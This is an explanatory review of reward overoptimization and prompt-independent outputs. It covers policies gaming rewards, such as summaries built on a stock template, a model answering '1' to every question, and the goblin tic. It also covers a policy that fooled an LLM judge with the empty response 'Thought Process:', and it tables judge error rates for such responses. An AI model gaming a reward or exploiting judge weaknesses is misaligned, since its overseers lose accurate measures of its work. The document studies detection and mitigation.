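# Prompt-independent outputs as a sign of reward overoptimization

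## What are prompt-independent outputs, and what is reward overoptimization?

A prompt-independent output is an answer, or part of an answer, that a language model produces about as often whatever the prompt is. Reward overoptimization is continuing to train a model to raise its score after the quality that the score is meant to measure has started to fall. Both can result from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and scoring instead of by copying examples. If a phrase or format earns a good score under every prompt, a model trained long enough on those scores may start using it under every prompt, even where it isn't needed. It is much less obvious that someone who sees a model repeating itself across unrelated prompts can conclude that its training has gone wrong.

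### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

The model can already write when this stage begins. It has learned to predict text from a very large collection, and its developers have usually also trained it on demonstrations of good answers. They keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, and train another copy, called the policy. Formally, the policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each prompt.

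In each training step, the policy samples one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function scores each answer. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples new answers from the slightly changed policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. This calculation doesn't compare answers across prompts, so a policy that drifts towards one stock answer for a thousand different questions isn't penalized for the repetition, as long as the stock answer outscores the other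 answers to each question.

Many set-ups limit overoptimization indirectly by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's, and a coefficient, β, sets its strength. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. But developers often omit it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with rule-based rewards, follows other recent work in setting β to zero. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained with no effective KL penalty even though their rewards came from fallible language models.

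The source of the reward depends on the task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. To give feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and can then score far more answers than people could read. For mathematics and code, an automatic check is often enough, such as whether the final number matches the known solution.

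Medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no such check, so developers have turned to language models as judges, which serve as another kind of reward model. In the setup Plesner and colleagues describe, each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight.

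### The rise and fall of true quality

A reward model imitates people's choices imperfectly, and a rubric lists only what its writer thought of. Training therefore maximizes a proxy reward, which can diverge from the true quality that developers wanted it to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, as judged by the same measure. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward is a flawed measure of quality.

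The standard experiment on reward overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team used 90% of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy alone and used the gold model to score its answers. The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy to imitate the complexity of human preferences, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains are too complex for a finite network to capture.

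As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the movement by the KL divergence between the policy and the initial model, which is zero when the two assign identical probabilities, and worked with its square root, d. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the curve that fitted their reinforcement learning runs was

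R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The original has α and β, but β already stands for the penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). By d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their curves peaked later and higher. More comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance.

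The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The formula for the gold score is different, but the score again rises and then falls. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the chosen answer was a sponge, which had a good gold score. With a hundred, it was a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score below zero. Results on single questions are noisy, and with 30,000 samples the chosen answer, a pothole, had a good gold score again. Still, the tornado shows that exploiting a proxy need not involve repetition, because it is a bad answer to this riddle and would be no use as an answer to anything else.

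Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers drifting outside the range that the reward model saw in training. They show that if the proxy were the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but keep rising. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will then keep lengthening them after the extra length has stopped helping. Because an answer can be long under any prompt, this kind of flaw can change answers to unrelated prompts in the same way.

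In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The policy ended closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

### What later work kept and changed

The rise and fall also appears in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm is less certain than the general shape.

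Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. If the policy can move far enough, the best attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since the square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. However, they selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

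One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every variant they tested.

Yang and colleagues found the pattern with language-model judges and rubrics. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions with both the cheap judge that supplied the training reward and a stronger judge from another company. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell by a few points, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more, to about 22 points below its peak by step 600.

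The decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the top-ranked answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour something that optimization can produce more of. Two of the judges used by Plesner and colleagues agreed about equally well with frontier models on hard medical questions, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of roughly 0.76 for both. Training against one of them, Gemma 4 26B, gave one of the better policies in the study. The other judge was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and training that same model against its own judgments left it worse than before training. They did not establish why, but a judge's average accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how far a policy can exploit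 it.

### Three grades of prompt independence

Prompt independence comes in degrees, and three are worth keeping apart. The examples here are invented.

In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every prompt, so you can't infer the prompt from the output. For example, users who ask for a lasagne recipe, the capital of Peru or help with a crashing program all receive "Thank you for this thoughtful question. I want to give you the most accurate and helpful response possible."

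In a milder form, the policy fills a fixed template with a few words from the prompt. The lasagne question gets "Lasagne is a rich topic with several key dimensions. Let us look at the background of lasagne, the benefits of lasagne and the challenges of lasagne." The question about Peru gets the same paragraph with "the capital of Peru" in place of "lasagne". A reader learns as little as before but can easily match each answer to its question, so this policy would pass a test that checks only whether the answer identifies the prompt.

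In the mildest form of prompt independence, the model adds a marker to an answer that otherwise fits the prompt. For example, it might respond well to requests for a recipe, the capital of Peru and a program, but end all three replies with "Stay curious!" A marker is any word, phrase, topic or format whose frequency one can track across unrelated prompts, such as the goblins that became increasingly common in the metaphors of OpenAI's models. The answers still depend on their prompts almost as much as before, and one can detect the habit only by counting the marker.

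Some similarity between answers to different prompts is normal. Nearly every English answer contains the word "the", and a polite model will be polite on any topic. Comparing the trained model's outputs with the reference model's on the same prompts shows what training has added.

### Sameness as a symptom

Sameness across outputs is appealing as a warning sign mostly because it costs less to check than true quality. Plesner and colleagues recorded prices of $133.20 for grading a thousand medical tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of the training judge and could afford it only for periodic checks. Paying for a stronger judge also doesn't settle what true quality is. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges working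 from a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model as it was before training.

Checking for sameness across prompts, by contrast, doesn't require judging whether the answers are good. Training already produces answers to many prompts, so one can compare them with each other. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) use only the training samples to estimate how much a model's reasoning depends on its input, without labels or a second model. A check that needs so little could also catch habits that other checks miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that people discovered the model's creature references through complaints and odd encounters, not through a failing evaluation or a jump in a training metric.

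There is also some reason to expect prompt-independent outputs directly, because many rubrics contain the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that part of the reward on every prompt. Yang and colleagues report that late in their runs, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. They describe this for the period after true quality had peaked, so it is unclear whether anyone could have noticed the pattern in time to stop training.

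A diagnostic sign of overoptimization has to pass two tests. First, overoptimization must produce the sign, and second, the sign must imply overoptimization. A sign can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose that 20 of 100 training runs overoptimize, and that unusual sameness appears in 15 of those 20 but also in 16 of the 80 healthy runs, perhaps because their developers wanted a uniform format. The sign then catches most of the overoptimized runs, but slightly more than half of its alarms are false. The first test requires runs in which true quality is known to have fallen. The second requires runs chosen for their sameness, with true quality measured afterwards. Checking for sameness may take little work, but validating it as a sign requires the same laborious judgements of quality that it would replace.

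## When has a trained model given nearly the same answer to every prompt?

In at least four known training runs that plainly went wrong, the policy gave unrelated prompts nearly the same answer, or answers that had a large part in common. The evidence ranges from a second-hand story to measurements taken throughout training.

### Stories that ended at a wedding

The least documented case is a secondhand account in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer known as Janus. When the researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, a team there was training a GPT model to continue texts, using a reward model that scored how positive each continuation was, and accidentally trained it too far. Whatever text the policy had to continue, it eventually arrived at a wedding party. The story usually led there coherently, but in at least one sample the policy ended the story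 with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

A comment under the post suggests that the reward model scored only the sentiment of the continuation, and probably gave weddings a higher probability of being positive than other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring ending however the story began. When a reward s(y) depends only on the output y, the same output maximizes it for every prompt x. A reward r(x, y) for doing what the user asks usually has a different best output for each prompt, because the best reply to a request for a lasagne recipe is a terrible reply to a question about Peru.

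The explanation is plausible, but the story is an anecdote, published without the samples or training curves needed to test it. In the same post, Janus originally attributed the stock answers of another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Janus corrected this after several credible sources said that OpenAI had probably trained that model by some other method. The correction doesn't contradict the wedding story, but it means that a model can acquire stock answers in other ways and that outsiders can easily guess wrong about the cause.

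### Summaries that all pleaded for help

An OpenAI team had published samples of a similar failure two years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or word pieces, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They added a KL penalty partly to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

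They then tested the effect of too much optimization by training policies with different penalty strengths against an early version of the reward model and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a gold model in place of human raters.

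The published samples come from a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model had reached 250. By comparison, picking the best of 2,048 samples produces a divergence of only about 6.6, although reinforcement learning diverges further than best-of-n for the same reward. One Reddit user's landlord had failed to repair a fridge. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", mentions a compromise offer followed by three question marks, describes damage to the lease and ends with "pls halp". Another user wanted to learn gymnastics, and the policy summarized his post as if he were stubbornly putting it off and harming his academic progress.

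All eight published samples contain "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght", "dumbass" and "pls", and six contain "stubbornly". The policy had evidently learned a template with gaps for the culprit, the offence and what suffered as a result. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post, so a reader could match them to their posts as easily as with the invented lasagne template.

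Their tests of the reward models suggest where part of the template came from. Many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The reward models sometimes preferred such an ending even when it made no sense. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model chose the original summary over one with "What should I do?" added only 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also undervalued brevity. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.2 per cent of the time, but the model did so only 63.6 per cent of the time.

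The policy that wrote the strange summaries had trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, though apparently an earlier version than the one in these tests. The link is therefore likely but unproven, and the tests don't explain the swearing. The case is much better supported than the wedding story, because human raters established that quality had fallen and anyone can read the samples. But eight selected examples can't show how often the template appeared.

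### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy whose responses lost all connection to their prompts, unlike the wedding stories and the summaries. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge judged that the response matched the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

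During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The team then ran the finished policy on 5,000 other questions. For 94.26 per cent of them, the entire response was "Thought Process:". For another 3 per cent it was "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variations on that sentence. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these responses correct.

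A response drawn from this distribution can carry only about half a bit of information about the question, while telling 5,000 questions apart takes 12.3 bits. People have also written constant answers by hand to win benchmarks, but in this run ordinary training produced one unintentionally.

To see whether other judges had the same weakness, the team tested twelve judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer. Every acceptance was therefore an error. The responses included a single space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table lists each judge's average error rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

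| Judge | Average error (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

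These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer judges. A judge's performance on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B did, with a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), yet it accepted empty responses five times as often. Asking the judges to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the larger model's error rate to 50.9 per cent but raised the smaller one's to 40.4 per cent.

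Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining, which produced the two Master-RM judges at the bottom of the table. They took an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 that consisted only of the first sentence of a worked solution, all labelled as wrong. They kept the ten test responses out of the training data. Agreement with human graders stayed high, at 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

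Most of the improvement seems to have come from the original 160,000 examples. Other researchers had used those examples alone to build Multi-sub RM from the same Qwen2.5-7B model. Its average error was 1.1 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the unmodified model, which worked from a different prompt. The additional examples helped more with the worst case, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. These figures are for a fixed list of responses, though, and a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The team found new ones fairly easily by looking for sentences similar to those on the list. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

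A judge's acceptance of "Thought Process:" seems to depend largely on seeing the question. When the team removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on harder mathematics. On the open-ended questions of NaturalReasoning it fell much less, from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

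Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. Such a judge uses the question but overlooks the response. The effect on the policy is much the same, since it can leave solving the question to the judge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that empty responses will succeed most often on questions the judge can solve. Qwen2.5-72B fits this prediction, with an error rate of 87.6 per cent on grade-school problems and 54.0 per cent on AIME, a set of very hard competition problems. But LLaMA3-70B had a higher error rate on the hard problems (89.1 per cent) than on the easy ones (83.4 per cent).

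### Voting for the same answer

Even a reward computed without a reward model or judge can favour a constant answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied methods that train on mathematics questions without using the known solutions. In the simplest one, the policy answers each question eight times, and a response earns a point if its final answer matches the most common of the eight, on the assumption that the most common answer is usually right. However, a policy that answers "1" to every question earns the point every time, because all eight answers match.

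This doesn't yet explain why the answer should be the same for different questions. A policy that settled on a separate fixed answer for each question would earn just as much. Ye and colleagues trace the convergence to parameters that all questions share. In their simplified model, the policy gives each possible answer k a score for question x, and a higher score means a higher probability:

ℓₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

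Here h(x) is the policy's internal representation of question x, wₖ is the set of weights for answer k, and bₖ is a constant that raises or lowers the score of answer k by the same amount for every question.

Suppose five of the eight responses to one question answer "1". The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. After the usual GRPO normalization, each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29. Training then increases b₁ in proportion to the summed advantages of the five. This makes "1" slightly more probable for every other question too, so it gets more votes, which increases b₁ again. When all eight responses to a question agree, their rewards are equal, so they no longer change the policy.

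Ye and colleagues call the end state "global mode collapse", meaning a single answer shared by all inputs. "Mode collapse" alone usually means a loss of variety in the answers to one prompt. They prove that training can be drawn into this state, but not that every run must end there. Learning would also stop for a policy with a separate fixed answer to each question, so the argument for a single answer depends on the shared constants.

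Their experiments support this. During training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 (apparently out of 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable format), while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. By the last 50 steps, the model was answering "1" to practically every question, which was correct for about 2.4 per cent of them.

The text before the final answer could still fit the question. In one published example, the policy had to add the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave its answer as 1. Changing only the final answer earns the reward with little KL penalty, because the penalty applies to each token and the answer takes up very few of them. The overall KL divergence therefore stayed low during this collapse, whereas it surged in Zhao and colleagues' run. Monitoring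 overall KL would have detected only the collapse in their run.

Ye and colleagues also tested the cause by excluding the final answer's tokens from the policy update, so that agreement could strengthen only the reasoning before the answer. With this exclusion, runs remained stable through ten passes over the training data, and the collapse returned when the team undid the change. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual reward signal still caused no collapse. At half the signal, accuracy declined gradually, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. There is no comparable experiment for the wedding story or the summaries.

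Qwen3-14B-Base, a stronger starting model, degraded less. When it was trained by majority vote, its accuracy rose from 76.3 to 79.8 per cent and then fell to 75.1 per cent. Even then, it was right three quarters of the time, so it can't have been giving every prompt the same answer.

Rewarding certainty can lead a model to give nearly the same answer to every prompt, as rewarding agreement through voting can. On open-ended writing tasks, the team rewarded a policy for low entropy, which means putting nearly all the probability on one continuation, and its answer to almost every task became three dots. A policy trained with another voting method, which also compares answers to paraphrased questions, drifted towards high uncertainty instead. With rewards from models that grade the reasoning, accuracy fell from about 53 per cent to 2 per cent or less within 40 steps, but that drop alone doesn't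 show whether the answers became the same.

### What the collapses share and where they differ

In all four cases, the policy learned a response that earned a high reward on almost any prompt and was easier to produce than good work. This can happen even when the reward function has access to the prompt, because the reward may still not depend on the prompt in the right way. The reward model for summaries scored each summary together with its post, and the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" was given both the question and the correct answer.

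The cases also differ in how predictable the repeated content was. Testing the sentiment model on many kinds of story before training might have shown how highly it scored weddings. Similar testing did expose the judges' flaw, using a list of ten empty responses. It would not predict the repeated answer under a majority vote, which does not inherently favor "1" over "2". The winning answer depends on the policy's habits and on chance early in training, so identifying it requires watching the outputs.

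Whether a model's outputs seem independent of the prompt also depends on which outputs, and which parts of them, one examines. The wedding came at the end of a story whose opening still followed the prompt. The summaries had a fixed style but varied in their details, and the voting policy gave the same answer even where the reasoning above it varied. Only the "Thought Process:" policy would fail every reasonable test of whether its responses depend on the question.

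These cases show that overoptimization can end in near-identical answers, but they give little evidence of how often it does. People noticed them because the results or the training curves were bizarre. Developers are also unlikely to release a policy that answers "1" to every question, whereas OpenAI released models that mentioned goblins in otherwise useful answers.

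## How does one rewarded word, topic or format spread to unrelated prompts?

A rewarded habit can spread to unrelated prompts in two ways. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which can make the word appear in new settings. The best-documented case is the spread of the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models, because the company could examine its own training samples, rewards and user traffic.

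### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The first clear sign appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how many users would have seen either word. The company didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

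A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful, enthusiastic and appreciative of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

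That concentration doesn't show that training was responsible, since instructions to be playful might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. The team therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare the rewards for training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, the difference can't come from some tasks tending to produce both goblins and high scores. GRPO and similar algorithms also compare outputs for the same task, so training can reinforce outputs that have such an advantage.

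This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the third of mentions that came from elsewhere. The team tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The Nerdy reward applied only when those instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In a made-up example, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 20 with the instructions, they rose from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000 without them.

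### Shared parameters and recycled text

The simplified model that Ye and colleagues used for the answer "1" predicts this equal proportional rise. Raising an output's shared constant b by δ multiplies its odds by e^δ under every prompt. For a rare word, odds and probability are almost the same, so the word becomes more common by the same factor everywhere. A real model could learn to mention goblins only when it sees the Nerdy instructions, but the Nerdy reward never scored answers without those instructions, so it couldn't reduce goblin mentions there.

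Habits can spread this way without any recycled text. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed sets of example answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most examples combined a desired habit with an unwanted one, such as answering in French but in capital letters. The researchers attached an instruction that asked for the unwanted habit, hoping the model would show it only when asked. The unwanted habit still appeared in answers to prompts that didn't ask for it.

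Leakage fell substantially when the researchers added contrasting examples. They took the 5 per cent of examples without the unwanted habit, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the habit. When some of these contrasting examples included the habit, leakage rose again. This suggests how recycled text could make leakage worse, because an answer that mentions goblins under an ordinary prompt shows the habit where it should be absent.

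OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which contain a verbal tic, and the tic becomes more frequent in the model's samples. Developers then use some of those samples for supervised training, and the next model produces the tic more readily. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised training data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

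The evidence for shared parameters is stronger than that for recycling. The Nerdy reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions also rose without them, which is hard to explain unless learning transferred between the two conditions. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would have made the case conclusive by ruling out some other incentive that favoured goblins everywhere. For recycling, the search showed that the training data contained the necessary text, but not how much difference it made. OpenAI later filtered creature words out of its training data, but it also removed the faulty reward, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in any later decline in goblins.

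### Why GPT-5.5 was affected

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and published its explanation on 29 April. It didn't say exactly when it found the cause, but this was months after it first clearly saw the problem, and GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. It could have learned this from recycled text, or from the Nerdy reward if its own training still included it.

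OpenAI employees noticed the creatures as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a stopgap, the company instructed the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which hides the tendency without removing it. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

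A LessWrong post, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for, and that a slight bias in formatting, or in how often a model uses its tools, would be much harder to spot. That seems right. The post also guesses that behavior rewarded in one condition spreads to others far more often than the known cases suggest, which is possible, but it offers no data.

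### Was "goblin" itself rewarded?

OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But the reward was meant to favour playfulness, and the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other respects. One could test whether the creature itself raised the score by replacing the goblin in a finished answer with an equally playful comparison without a creature, then scoring the answer again. OpenAI reports no such test. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that training reinforced something broader than one word.

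A habit can grow even if the reward function gives it no weight. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be 1 for an answer that contains the habit and 0 for any other answer, and let T be the average of s, which is the share of answers with the habit. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of a particular answer. The change in T is then

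ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers mention a creature, and that one step makes those answers 10 per cent more likely on average. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.10 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.002, so the share rises to 2.2 per cent. It makes no difference to this calculation whether the answers became more likely because of the creature or because of the good joke in the next sentence. Soubki and colleagues compare the effect to a Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

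They tested the idea by training a small Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right only 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training.

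The equation tracked these changes closely, but it is true by definition, so the agreement mainly confirms that the researchers estimated its terms well. It accounts for a change between two versions of a model and doesn't predict the next change. Following suggestions was also useful in those runs, because suggestions were right half the time and a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so the habit was less of a by-product than the foxes' ears.

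De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured how far changes in writing style followed the reward. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from novels and had the model judge which of its own arguments were better. They compared its answers on the first and second passes through the dilemmas, using 101 features of style. About half of the features that changed consistently were significantly linked to the reward, and 82 per cent of those moved in the direction associated with higher reward. "Must" and "should" had the strongest link, and their use rose by about one standard deviation.

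The prompts asked for arguments from five ethical traditions, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, but 86 per cent of the features moved in the same direction under all five. The new style also appeared in tasks outside the training. In replies to requests for everyday advice, the share of indirect, hedged answers fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

Some features, including bullet points and phrases echoing the scholarly role assigned in the prompt, spread even though the reward slightly disfavoured them. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a more extreme example from a run that trained a model to write database queries. None of the first 400 training outputs wrapped the query in explanatory prose, but 391 of the last 400 did. The reward did not rise as the format spread. The judge did not penalize the format, but the final test rejected it, and the model scored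 zero. This happened in only one run, but it shows that a format can become nearly universal without evidence that it increased the reward.

Even a style that helps at first can spread too far. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* describes a model that learned to write programs with several helper functions because such programs tended to pass more tests.

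The 2026 paper reports that at the next training step, the model wrote elaborate helper functions but gave none of them the name the task required, so the programs failed.

### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier case. To train a model to be harmless, a language model compared pairs of answers against written principles and chose the less harmful one. A reward model learned from those choices and from human judgements of helpfulness. When training went on too long, the policy became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful replies.

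In a published example, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model rejects the idea and explains why, then tells the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." That ending would fit almost any provocative prompt. The researchers called this Goodharting, citing Gao and colleagues, but they did not count such phrases or measure how much worse the phrases made the answers.

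The reassurance also spread less widely than the goblins did. It appeared on the kind of prompt for which harmlessness training had rewarded it, and *Constitutional AI* doesn't report it in answers to ordinary requests. The paper lists several changes that seemed to help, including rewriting the principles to discourage preachy overreactions and limiting the judging model's recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. When that model reasoned before choosing, it almost always gave its choice a probability close to 100 per cent, and policies trained on those probabilities gave more extreme answers. With the limit, even a choice made with near certainty counted as only a mild preference.

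### Words that raters slightly prefer

Many people have complained about stock vocabulary in AI writing, but there are fewer good measurements of it. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. They reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

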